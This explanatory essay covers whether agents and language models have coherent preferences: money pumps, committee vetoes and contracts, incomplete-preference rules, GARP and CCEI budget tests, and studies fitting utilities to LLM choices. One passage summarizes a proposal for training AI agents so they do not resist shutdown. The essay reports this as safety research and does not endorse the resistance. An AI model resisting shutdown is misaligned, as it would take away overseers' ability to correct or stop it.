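The second row is better than the first for David with the utilities given, but it would be worse if David valued anchovy at more than 5 (and sausage at more still). The third row is better for both agents whatever they think of anchovy, because it only moves 4.8 percent of the outcomes from mushroom to pepperoni. If David keeps the veto, a gap remains between anchovy and pepperoni, but a utility function can now give those two the same number because both rank above mushroom and below sausage. So the contract always leaves the two agents with a utility function, though which one they get depends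 on chance.

The general argument works the same way. As long as a group's preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract moves probability from a worse option to a better one without changing the probability of the third. The group therefore has a reason to keep signing contracts until a utility function fits its choices. If this is right, coherence and efficiency are linked after all, because a group without a utility function misses gains that all its members would welcome. Wentworth and Lorell cheekily conclude that economists who deny that markets have a representative agent should be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

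### What the contract requires

The contract has to be enforceable, because once John has a mushroom pizza and is offered anchovy, he would rather use his veto than keep his promise. People rely on courts or reputation to hold each other to such promises. Software agents that can read each other's code, a possibility Hadfield and Koh discuss, might need neither.

John and David must also agree on how likely each offer is. The probability of 7/9 is right only if every pizza is equally likely to be offered. If offers of pepperoni were more common, David would have to give up the veto less often to keep anchovy at 16.8 percent. When their forecasts differ, there may be no probability that both like, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help them reach an agreement.

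Many different contracts would benefit both sides, and the two sides may fail to agree on one. Wentworth and Lorell assume that they do agree. A commenter on the post doubted this, pointing out that contracts cost money to draw up. The commenter also cited the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a buyer and a seller who keep their valuations private cannot be sure of completing every worthwhile trade.

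The members' foresight is also inconsistent. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but when they trade they consider only whether the next pizza is better than the one they have. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest two ways to resolve it. A far-sighted designer or a training process might set the preferences of short-sighted agents. Or the members might value each pizza by what they can later trade it for. Those values would change as time runs out and the members get new information, so the contract would have to specify a policy for all those circumstances.

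Finally, the offers must have some chance of arriving. Another commenter imagined two castaways and a rescue boat with room for one. Neither would agree to be left behind, and no later offer could reverse the outcome. When the relevant trade has zero probability, the group gains nothing by completing its preferences, and the argument shows only that the group would not mind doing so.

### Avoiding losses without filling the gaps

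The philosopher Elliott Thornley had already disputed the idea behind this debate in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). AI safety researchers often cite theorems as showing that an agent who does not maximize expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems and found that none of them proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives expected utility from axioms such as completeness and does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

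Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a short theorem. If an agent prices every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences contain no three-step cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. Shah agreed that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap.

To show that gaps in preferences need not leave an agent worse off, Thornley generalizes the refusal of the bruised apple into a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent turned down earlier. Thornley proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

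In the pizza example the group loses in a different way: it refuses anchovy, so it never gets the chance to trade it for pepperoni. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley attributed this to the short-sighted veto rule and suggested another rule, Caprice, under which an agent rules out any series of trades if another available series is at least as good by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among those that remain. An agent that knows it can trade anchovy for pepperoni will not stay with mushroom. It still has a gap between anchovy and pepperoni, and may choose either in other situations.

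Thornley added that an agent who does not foresee the offer of pepperoni won't know it has missed anything, and so has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers will come, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the real world. Thornley then extended the rule to uncertain offers. If the agent has a 50 percent chance of being offered pepperoni later, and would accept it with probability p, then taking anchovy is a lottery with a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and anchovy otherwise. The agent compares this lottery with mushroom, and whichever it picks, it has not chosen a dominated option.

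A single agent with gaps in its preferences can use Caprice to plan, but two separate agents would need to make much the same promises as in the contract. John will accept anchovy only if he can trust David not to veto pepperoni afterwards, and David would rather keep anchovy once they have it. Thornley's reply therefore undermines the claim that every advanced agent must have complete preferences, but it does not give a group a way to capture these gains without enforcement.

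### Whether a plan fills the gaps anyway

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this reply into formal results. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never chooses to accept a sure loss or forgo a sure gain. The starting requirement, which is weaker than transitivity, is that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference.

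When offers are known, an agent that meets this requirement is unexploitable even if it never looks ahead. To be opportunistic as well, it must follow a rule Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent that combines this rule with backward reasoning is also opportunistic under uncertainty, in decision trees of any size.

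An agent that follows the rule could still drift towards complete preferences, which Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen argues, with Eric Chen, that this does not happen when the agent knows the possible offers. They compare the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can tell which one it will reach, but it could equally have walked to the other. Some drift is possible if unexpected options appear. Petersen shows that this drift is limited when options fall into classes and the agent can rank options within a class but not across classes. The agent then always continues to choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

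Wentworth objected in the comments that this moves all the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen replied that an agent that picks B today when A was available might pick A tomorrow, so its choice of B does not reveal a preference. They agreed that what matters is whether the gap shows up in behaviour, and Petersen said this still needed a proof for the kind of agent Thornley has in mind.

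If the members of a group can randomize among plans, then any plan that is not dominated maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. A group that sticks to such a plan therefore acts like a single utility maximizer while the plan lasts. On another run, the same group might settle on a plan with different weights. Each run would then fit a different utility function, and the pooled runs would fit a random utility model.

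*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025, revised January 2026) contains the latest version of the argument. Thornley proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which shutdown comes at the same time, so that they do not resist being shut down. On Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses randomly. Wentworth's committee instead keeps what it already has when it lacks a preference. Thornley notes that some menus have no obvious status quo to keep. The forced-choice questions that researchers give language models usually have none.

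Thornley now answers the money pump with resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson considers this irrational because it lets the past affect the agent's preferences. Thornley considers it enough that engineers can build agents that choose this way. Thornley also says that the proposed agents would have complete preferences once deployed, which narrows the disagreement. They would act like expected utility maximizers that are certain they cannot affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. No theorem yet shows that an unexploitable agent must have complete preferences, but the leading proposal for agents with incomplete preferences still describes behaviour that a utility function can largely represent.

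### Members whose own preferences run in circles

Everyone in this exchange assumes that the members are coherent, but language models may not be. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that the money pump against intransitive preferences is more serious than the one against incomplete preferences. It also argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it includes the principle that an agent should never disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative.

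Vetoes can prevent a committee from trading in a circle even when some members have cyclic preferences. If the committee accepts a trade only when every member strictly prefers it, it can return to where it started only if every member would accept the same circle of trades. One coherent member is enough to prevent this, because that member's utility would have to rise with every trade and yet end where it started. Two members with opposite cycles also block each other, but the committee then accepts no trades among those options.

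Suppose John prefers pepperoni to mushroom, mushroom to anchovy and anchovy to pepperoni, while David's utilities stay the same. The committee will trade mushroom for pepperoni and then pepperoni for anchovy, since both members approve each step. It stops there because David won't go back to mushroom. The committee's preferences are not transitive, because it refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy directly, but they contain no cycle, so they meet Petersen's starting requirement. Outsiders can't exploit the committee by leading it through a cycle of trades, but its own trades take John from mushroom to anchovy, even though John prefers mushroom.

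The argument for contracts is weaker because it assumes that the members eventually run out of contracts they would all prefer. If David shared John's cycle, both would always prefer a contract for a different one of the three pizzas, and they might never stop renegotiating. Vetoes also don't protect a trader in a market, where the others care only about their own holdings. A trader with a cycle can lose money to anyone who finds it, and as wealth moves to more coherent traders, the market's total purchases increasingly reflect their preferences.

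Copies of one AI model are likely to share any preference cycle the model has, so giving each copy a veto would not prevent a money pump. Vetoes do filter out independent errors, but they also block many good trades. If each of three copies judges a trade correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three approve a bad trade only 2.7 percent of the time and a good trade only 34 percent of the time. The committee is hard to exploit mainly because it rarely trades.

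## Tests with budgets and prices

A group of AI agents needs protection from its members' preference cycles only if the members have such cycles. Economists have looked for them in people's purchases since the 1960s, and researchers now give language models the same test. Budgets are useful here because prices help separate strict preference from indifference. Someone who pays 12 dollars for one basket when another costs 9 could have had the other basket plus 3 dollars' worth of goods. If they prefer having more, indifference can't explain the purchase.

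### From purchases to a utility function

Suppose an agent buys bundle x_t at prices p_t. It spends p_t · x_t, which is each quantity times its price, added up. If another bundle x_s would have cost no more at those prices, the choice directly reveals that the agent likes x_t at least as much as x_s. If x_s would have cost less, the preference is strict. These comparisons also form chains: if the agent reveals a preference for the first bundle over the second and for the second over the third, we infer that it prefers the first to the third. GARP is the requirement that

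$$x_t \text{ revealed preferred to } x_s \;\Longrightarrow\; p_s \cdot x_t \,\ge\, p_s \cdot x_s$$

In other words, the agent never buys x_s when something it has shown it likes at least as much would have cost less.

To check a record of choices, we can draw a point for each bundle the agent bought and an arrow from it to every other bundle in the record that the agent could have afforded instead. Then we look for cycles of arrows. A cycle doesn't violate GARP if each arrow in it points to a bundle that would have cost exactly as much as the one the agent bought, because the agent may be indifferent between them. If any arrow in a cycle points to a bundle that would have been cheaper, the choices violate GARP.

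The discussion of random shoppers used two weeks of shopping, with a weekly income of 12 and prices of (1, 2) in the first week and (2, 1) in the second. One shopper buys (6, 3) in the first week and (5, 2) in the second. The second bundle would have cost 9 in the first week, so an arrow runs from (6, 3) to (5, 2). No arrow runs back, because (6, 3) would have cost 15 in the second week. The graph has no cycle, so the shopper passes.

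The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that passing is enough for a utility function to exist. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews gives the theorem as an equivalence between three statements. The choices satisfy GARP; some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the quantities explains them; and we can find a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each choice such that, for every pair of choices,

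$$u_s - u_t \;\le\; \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

Here u_t is the utility of bundle x_t and λ_t is the utility of an extra dollar at time t. The inequality means that x_s can be better than x_t by at most its extra cost, converted into utility. If x_s was cheaper, it must be worse by at least the saving, also converted into utility.

For our shopper the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ 3λ₂. Setting u₁ = 3, u₂ = 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them, and we can then build a utility function by taking the lower of two straight-line valuations, one for each week:

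$$U(x, y) = \min\{\,x + 2y - 9,\;\; 2x + y - 12\,\}$$

This function gives (6, 3) a utility of 3 and (5, 2) a utility of 0. In the first week, x + 2y can't exceed 12, so no affordable bundle has a utility above 3. In the second week, 2x + y can't exceed 12, so no affordable bundle has a utility above 0. Many other functions would also fit the two purchases.

The random shopper who bought (2, 5) and then (5, 2) fails the test. Each bundle would have cost only 9 in the other week, so arrows run both ways between them. The inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. No utility function that increases with quantity can explain these purchases.

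### How serious a violation is

A series of choices either satisfies GARP or violates it, and few people satisfy it over a long series. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which counts x_t as revealed preferred to x_s only if x_s would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent on x_t. Lowering e removes arrows from the graph, and the CCEI is the largest e at which no violation remains. In the last example, both arrows disappear once 12e falls below 9, so the CCEI is 0.75. We can still find a utility function for this shopper if we only require it to rank each purchase above the bundles that were more than 25 percent cheaper.

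Andrews points out that the CCEI can be 1 even when choices violate GARP. Suppose the second shopper buys (2, 5) in the first week as before, but (4, 4) in the second. In the first week (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12, and in the second (2, 5) would have cost 9. This violates GARP, but the slightest reduction in e removes the first arrow, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws the prices at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget and decides each case separately.

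The CCEI also depends entirely on the worst cycle, so a single bad choice can give a low score to an otherwise consistent record. The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the choices that satisfy GARP together. It is 50 percent for the shopper with (2, 5) and (5, 2), but 96 percent for someone who makes one bad choice in 25. Computing it is slow for large sets of choices because the problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026) gives a formulation in which the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of choices rather than to its square. This is useful for testing language models, which can answer far more questions than a person in a laboratory.

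A money-pump index measures how much an exploiter could gain as a share of the shopper's spending. A trader could buy (2, 5) at the second week's prices for 9 and sell it to the shopper at the first week's prices for 12, then buy (5, 2) at the first week's prices for 9 and sell it at the second week's prices for 12. The trader makes 6 out of the 24 that the shopper spends, or 25 percent. For the shopper who buys (4, 4) the figure is 12.5 percent, so this index detects the violation that the CCEI misses. Its drawback, according to Andrews, is that it can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

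### Budgets that almost anyone would pass

A high score means little if the budgets give an agent few chances to contradict itself. If income changes but prices don't, the budget lines are parallel, and an agent that spends its whole budget cannot violate GARP, whatever it chooses. In the two-week example the lines do cross, but eight in nine shoppers choosing at random would still get a perfect score.

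Researchers therefore report how random choosers do on the same budgets. In Stephen Bronars's 1987 version, a computer picks a point uniformly at random on each budget line, repeats this for many simulated subjects, and counts how many violate GARP. A real subject's pass is more informative when more of the simulated subjects fail.

With only two goods, choices that form a cycle, even one as long as the coffee drinker's, always include two that directly contradict each other. Experiments with two goods are easy to explain and draw, but they can't detect an agent whose choices are consistent in pairs and inconsistent only in longer chains.

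An agent can also beat random choice without comparing bundles. One that always spends half its budget on each good passes the test on any set of budgets, and so does one that always buys only the first good.

### Language models with points to spend

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind on a language model. It used GPT-3.5, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still the standard one. The researchers told the model to act as a human decision maker and, in each of four domains, had it divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, at prices that varied at random. The pairs of goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They ran each series of 25 decisions 100 times and also tested 347 Americans, divided among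 three versions of the tasks.

GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the domain. Its average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999, while people averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The budgets made GARP hard to satisfy by chance, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated it. The researchers also checked that the model bought less of a good when its relative price rose, which an agent that always buys the same good would not do.

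But the model may have passed by following a simple rule. When Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to the pooled runs, they got nearly the same one in every domain:

$$U = \alpha\, x_1^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, x_2^{\rho}$$

with α between 0.50 and 0.51 and ρ between 0.47 and 0.52 (for risk, x₁ is the larger payoff). People's estimates ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 for α and from 0.33 to 0.98 for ρ. When both parameters are exactly one half, the best choice is to divide the points in proportion to what a point buys. If a point buys three units of the first good or one of the second, the agent puts 75 points on the first and 25 on the second. The prompt stated the exchange rates in just this form, as units per point, so GPT-3.5 could have produced coherent choices by copying their ratio. That would also explain why it treated a stranger's money almost exactly like its own, and tomatoes like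 meat.

The scores fell when the researchers changed the format. In one version they stated the same prices as points per unit. The average CCEI dropped to about 0.90 for risk, 0.88 for time, 0.89 for food and 0.70 for dividing money with a stranger. In that last task, the model now tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become more expensive. In another version the model had to pick one of 11 bundles from the budget line, and the averages were between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" under the unfamiliar prices and "all or nothing" with the list of options. This can't be the whole explanation, at least for the prices. An agent that split every budget equally would have passed, so the model must have switched between rules.

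Later models score well in the standard format. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models on 25 decisions in each of two domains, and all of them scored significantly higher than random choosers. In a comparison published online by LIRIS, a French computer science laboratory, GPT-4.5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 both got a perfect CCEI. If a model that small can get a perfect score, the standard test no longer separates good choosers from mediocre ones. Models also remain sensitive to format. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models were coherent about economic content but were still affected by economically irrelevant features of the question.

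### Moral answers with a budget

Budget tests can also be applied to moral judgments. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied GARP to 39 models' ratings of five moral statements, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, and another was that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits a great deal.

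A shopper is assumed to want more of each good, but a model may prefer an answer in the middle of the scale to stronger agreement. Seror therefore started each round from an extreme set of answers, such as strong disagreement with everything, and limited how far the model could move away from it. Each step cost 1 on four of the statements and 2 on the fifth, out of a budget of 12. Seror chose starting points from which the budget was too small to reach the model's unrestricted answers, so that further movement would always be desirable. With 32 starting points and five sets of prices, there were 160 rounds. In each, the model picked one of 100 sets of answers drawn at random from those that used up the budget.

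The raw scores were low, and the highest CCEI was 0.417. Seror regards them as lower bounds, since the 100 options may have left out the answers a consistent model would have given. He therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated series of random picks from the same options. Two models, versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored higher than at least 99 percent of the simulations. Five more scored higher than at least 95 percent, and another two scored higher than at least 90 percent.

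If all 39 models had picked at random, we would expect about two to pass at the 95 percent level, and seven or more would pass only about 0.3 percent of the time (assuming they picked independently). So some of the models probably had a consistent pattern. But 30 of the 39 failed the weakest version of the test. Passing also didn't track size or general ability. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters passed at the 95 percent level, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion did worse than 88 percent of the random simulations. Some models always chose the first option, and one Mistral model wrote that its answer was "just a random selection".

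Seror also fitted a utility function to each of the seven models that passed at 95 percent, but warned that none strictly satisfied GARP. Their ideal answers all fell between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the neutral 2.5. The small Llama model had answered 0 to every statement when it had no budget, so Seror suggests that it may have censored itself. But we would also expect ideals near the middle from a model that picks largely at random, because the starting points lie on all sides of the scale. The study is therefore better evidence that a few models' answers have some structure than that those models have moderate moral views.

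### What a pass certifies

Andrews argues that GARP has an advantage over the checklists of biases and errors that researchers often use to test language models. Because Afriat's theorem works in both directions, if a model's choices pass GARP, no further analysis of those choices could show that it was not maximizing some utility function. Researchers also do not need to supply correct answers, because the test uses only the model's own choices, and they can generate as many budgets as they like.

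An agent can pass GARP and still choose badly. Suppose it must divide points between two accounts, a fair coin toss decides which one pays out, and it always puts everything into account A. Its choices satisfy GARP, but when a point is worth twice as much in account B, it gives up half its expected winnings without reducing its risk. Andrews describes a stricter condition, due to Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, that holds exactly when some set of probabilities and some concave utility function for money together explain the choices. The agent passes that too, because its choices fit someone who is almost certain that A will pay. Andrews warns that a fully coherent model's beliefs and utility function "both could be terrible". In August 2026 Andrews knew of no study that had applied the stricter condition to language models, so the models' good scores on risky budgets don't yet show that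 they combine beliefs and preferences correctly.

Andrews also proposes training models on the axiom by penalizing them for the gap between their CCEI and 1. The agent that always chooses account A would incur no penalty, so Andrews would add the penalty to other training signals rather than replace them. The penalty also depends on which choices we treat as coming from one agent. Andrews would count it as a violation if a model contradicts itself when a problem is reworded, but would keep the role in the prompt fixed, since an economist and a grocery shopper may reasonably want different things. Roles do seem to matter. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "biotechnology expert" made models considerably less likely to satisfy GARP, although Chen and colleagues had found that changing the age, sex or education of GPT-3.5's character made no difference.

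Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, built the axiom into the training data instead. They trained Chronos-2, Amazon's time-series forecasting model, on 50,000 simulated consumers, each of whom made 50 choices among three goods. A program generated random ways of spending the budget and kept each one only if the consumer's choices so far, including the new one, satisfied GARP. The consumers were in effect Becker's random shoppers with the contradictory choices filtered out. By Afriat's theorem, a utility function fits each consumer's choices, even though the program didn't specify one.

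The researchers then gave the model the first 35 choices of each of 154 real people in a portfolio experiment and had it predict their later choices. Its error was 31 percent lower than the original Chronos-2's for the next choice and 17 to 18 percent lower over the next five, ten or fifteen. The predictions improved even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP themselves. When the model forecast ten choices ahead, its predictions were better than the original's for 121 people and worse for 33.

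It is less clear that the improvement came from the coherence of the consumers in the training data. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model with the untrained one and with random bundles, but not with a model trained on consumers who faced the same budgets and chose inconsistently. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice with prices and budgets. Chronos-2 also learned only to predict the choices of coherent consumers, not to choose coherently on somebody's behalf.

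### Scores that don't carry over

Economists have often treated a person's CCEI as a measure of how well they make decisions in general, and have linked it to income and wealth. That interpretation requires people who score well in one setting to score well in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025; a different Chen from the GPT-3.5 study) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They totaled each customer's meat and vegetable purchases by month over two years, and had the same customers make 22 choices between risky assets.

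The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shops. But the two scores were essentially uncorrelated across people, and the same was true of the Houtman-Maks and money-pump indices. In a second experiment, another 302 customers made choices about risk, food and sharing money. The correlations between these tasks were higher, at 0.25 to 0.41, so consistency carries over to some extent between similar laboratory tasks.

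Part of the explanation is probably that supermarket scores are unreliable. The same shoppers' scores in different pairs of years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19, which limits how strongly the scores can correlate with anything else. The researchers also shuffled each person's budget shares among the different occasions to simulate a random chooser with the same spending habits. In the experiment, 77 percent of people did significantly better than their random chooser, but in the supermarket only 23 percent did. The nearly identical average scores therefore meant quite different things, because supermarket budgets gave people fewer chances to choose inconsistently.

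Language models may be no more uniform in this respect, since GPT-3.5's scores fell substantially when only the wording of the prices changed. An AI agent that shops for a user also has to deal with discounts, changing stock and sellers who want its attention, none of which appear when a model divides 100 points between two goods.

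## Tests with pairwise choices

Budget tests need goods that come in quantities and have prices, so they can't be used to find out whether a language model would rather own a kayak or see global poverty fall by 10 percent. To compare outcomes like these, researchers describe two and make the model pick one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes and 23 models, and concluded that larger models have more coherent preferences.

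### From answers to utilities

The prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the world, labels them A and B, and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with only the letter. Some outcomes are personal, such as becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others concern the world, such as an asteroid strike, or AI, such as Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. The researchers ask each question 20 times, using a setting that lets the answers vary. Each outcome comes first in 10 of the 20. If the model picks one outcome in 14 answers, they record a 70 percent preference for it.

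Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers from each model. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask about only 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes, which is roughly 9,000 pairs, or 7 percent of the total. They start with random pairs, arranged so that every outcome appears equally often, and fit utilities to the answers. They then look for new pairs whose outcomes have similar fitted utilities and have appeared in few comparisons, collect the answers, and fit the utilities again. This saves effort because a model's choice between outcomes with very different utilities is usually predictable, but the researchers are less likely to notice when such a prediction is wrong.

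The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of outcome o has a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.36, while a horse has a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 0.64. The means differ by 0.6 and the variances add up to 1, so the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.6), or 73 percent. If both variances were four times as large, the probability would be Φ(0.3), or 62 percent. A computer searches for the means and variances that bring all the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed shares.

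Choices without cycles can still fit a Thurstonian model poorly. Suppose an AI model picks x over y 84 percent of the time, and y over z 84 percent of the time. A Thurstonian model that matches these shares must predict at least 84 percent for x over z, whatever the means and variances, and it predicts 98 percent if the three variances are equal. If the AI model picks x over z only 70 percent of the time, its choices contain no cycle, but the Thurstonian model fits them poorly.

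### Coherence in the models of 2024

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, all from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The correlation between accuracy and MMLU score was 0.76. For GPT-4o, the utilities correctly predicted the preferred outcome in 92 percent of the comparisons that the researchers had held back from the fit, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random.

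More capable models also had fewer cycles. When the researchers drew three outcomes at random, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1 percent of the time. GPT-4o's rate may have been slightly higher. The paper gives the logarithm of its cycle probability as −1.61, which corresponds to 2.5 percent if the logarithm is base 10, as in the paper's plot. Both rates are far below the 25 percent expected if a coin toss decided each of the three preferences.

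The researchers also found that more capable models were more decisive, and took this as a sign that the models' preferences were becoming complete. They measured decisiveness as the share of answers for each pair that went to the more popular outcome. This averaged 90.3 percent for GPT-4o and 58.7 percent for the random model, which is about what 20 coin tosses would give, since tosses rarely split evenly. But decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness, because an agent that is indifferent between every pair has complete preferences and could still split its answers equally every time.

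To test whether models follow expected utility theory, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the options, such as a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars and otherwise nothing, and fitted utilities to them in the same way. Suppose the fitted utilities are 1 for 100 dollars, −1 for nothing and −0.2 for the lottery. Expected utility theory predicts 0 for the lottery, so the error is 0.2. The average error was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.91 between error and exam score. The correlation was −0.77 for implicit lotteries, in which the model has to estimate the probabilities itself. For instance, a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election is a lottery over the possible candidates, and its utility was close to the average of the candidates' utilities, weighted by their chances.

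In the earlier example with tea, coffee and water, the agent's choices between lotteries set the scale of its utility function. Here the scale comes from noise, because the fit places two outcomes far apart if the model almost never reverses its choice between them. A model could maximize expected utility and still show errors, since how often it reverses a choice need not match how much risk it will accept. If the model has no clear preferences, small errors are little evidence that it maximizes expected utility. The error would be zero, for example, if every outcome and lottery had the same fitted utility.

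The study also looked for the utilities inside three Llama models using linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. The probes predicted choices barely better than chance in the model with 1 billion parameters, but nearly as well as the fitted utilities in the one with 70 billion. Such predictions don't show that the activations influence the choices.

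AI companies have since replaced all the leading models in the study. The study of task choices described earlier fitted utilities to newer models, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found few cycles when models such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose between investments. These results are consistent with the original findings, but both studies used narrower sets of options, and neither repeated the test with 500 outcomes.

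### One utility function for many runs

A utility function fitted in this way already describes a collection of runs, because each run of the model answers only one question. A single run therefore can't be transitive or intransitive, and the 1 percent rate of cycles is a property of the collection. A 70 percent preference is also a property of the collection, since each run picks either A or B.

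The pool itself matters for some purposes. For example, a company that deploys a thousand copies of a model cares how they choose on average, and that average seems fairly stable. *Utility Engineering* reports that the fitted means for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed with temperature, the setting that controls how much answers vary, with correlations above 0.99. The means were also similar when the researchers changed the language, the wording or the labels. But these checks compared utilities that already averaged over both orders of the options, so they can't show how strongly the order affects a single answer.

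Mazeika and colleagues also pooled choices from a simulated group. They had Llama 3.3 play American citizens with backgrounds drawn from census data and collected votes from several of them on each question. They then trained a small Llama model to reproduce the vote shares. On new questions, the small model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. A model that learns to follow majorities may also learn any cycles in their votes.

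### A model that always picks the first option

A model that ignores the outcomes and always picks whichever comes first would contradict itself when the order changes. In 20 questions about a kayak and a horse, it would pick the kayak the 10 times the kayak is first and the horse the other 10 times. Pooled together, these answers give each outcome 50 percent, and the same happens with every other pair. A Thurstonian model with equal means predicts Φ(0), which is exactly 50 percent, so it fits the pooled answers perfectly. The contradictory answers therefore look like indifference among all the outcomes, which is coherent.

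A common measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss. If a share q of the answers went to x and the fitted model predicted p, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\,q \ln p \;-\; (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

When q and p are both 0.5, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. If the model picks x 95 percent of the time and the fit predicts that rate correctly, the loss is 0.199. A loss near ln 2 therefore means that the fitted utilities are almost no help in predicting the model's choices. We can't determine the cause from the loss alone, as four imaginary choosers show.

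| Chooser | Picks x when x is first | Picks x when x is second | Pooled share for x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.693 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| Always picks x over y, y over z, and z over x | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.693 |
| Prefers x, but is strongly drawn to the first option | 98% | 13% | 56% | 0.687 |

The chooser with the cycle is perfectly predictable, but it gets the same loss as the coin tosser, whose choices are random. This is because a Thurstonian model with equal variances can do no better than predict 50 percent for all three pairs in either case.

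The last chooser prefers x and would choose it 75 percent of the time, at odds of 3 to 1, if position didn't matter. But being listed first multiplies an option's odds by 20, so the odds for x are 60 to 1 when x is first and 3 to 20 when it is second. Pooled across both orders, the share for x is 56 percent, which looks close to indifference. Pooling still gets the direction right because each option is listed first equally often, but it makes the preference look much weaker than it is.

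A researcher can distinguish these choosers by looking at the two orders separately and counting cycles before fitting utilities. The fitted utilities and their loss aren't enough to tell them apart.

### Position bias or indifference?

Real models sometimes favor an option because of its position. *Utility Engineering* reports that larger models show this bias less often, but that GPT-4o tended to answer A when it had no clear preference between two outcomes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored B. The paper argues that models answer this way to express indifference, since the question doesn't let them say they have no preference.

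GPT-4o was asked to choose between a car and a sum of money, with the options presented in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum was 10,000 dollars, and the car in both when it was 1,000. When the sum was 3,000 dollars, it chose the option labeled A in both orders, whichever outcome that was. The model evidently responds to the outcomes and falls back on A when they are close in value. For a wide range of models, the fitted utilities also predicted new choices much better when the researchers first averaged over the two orders.

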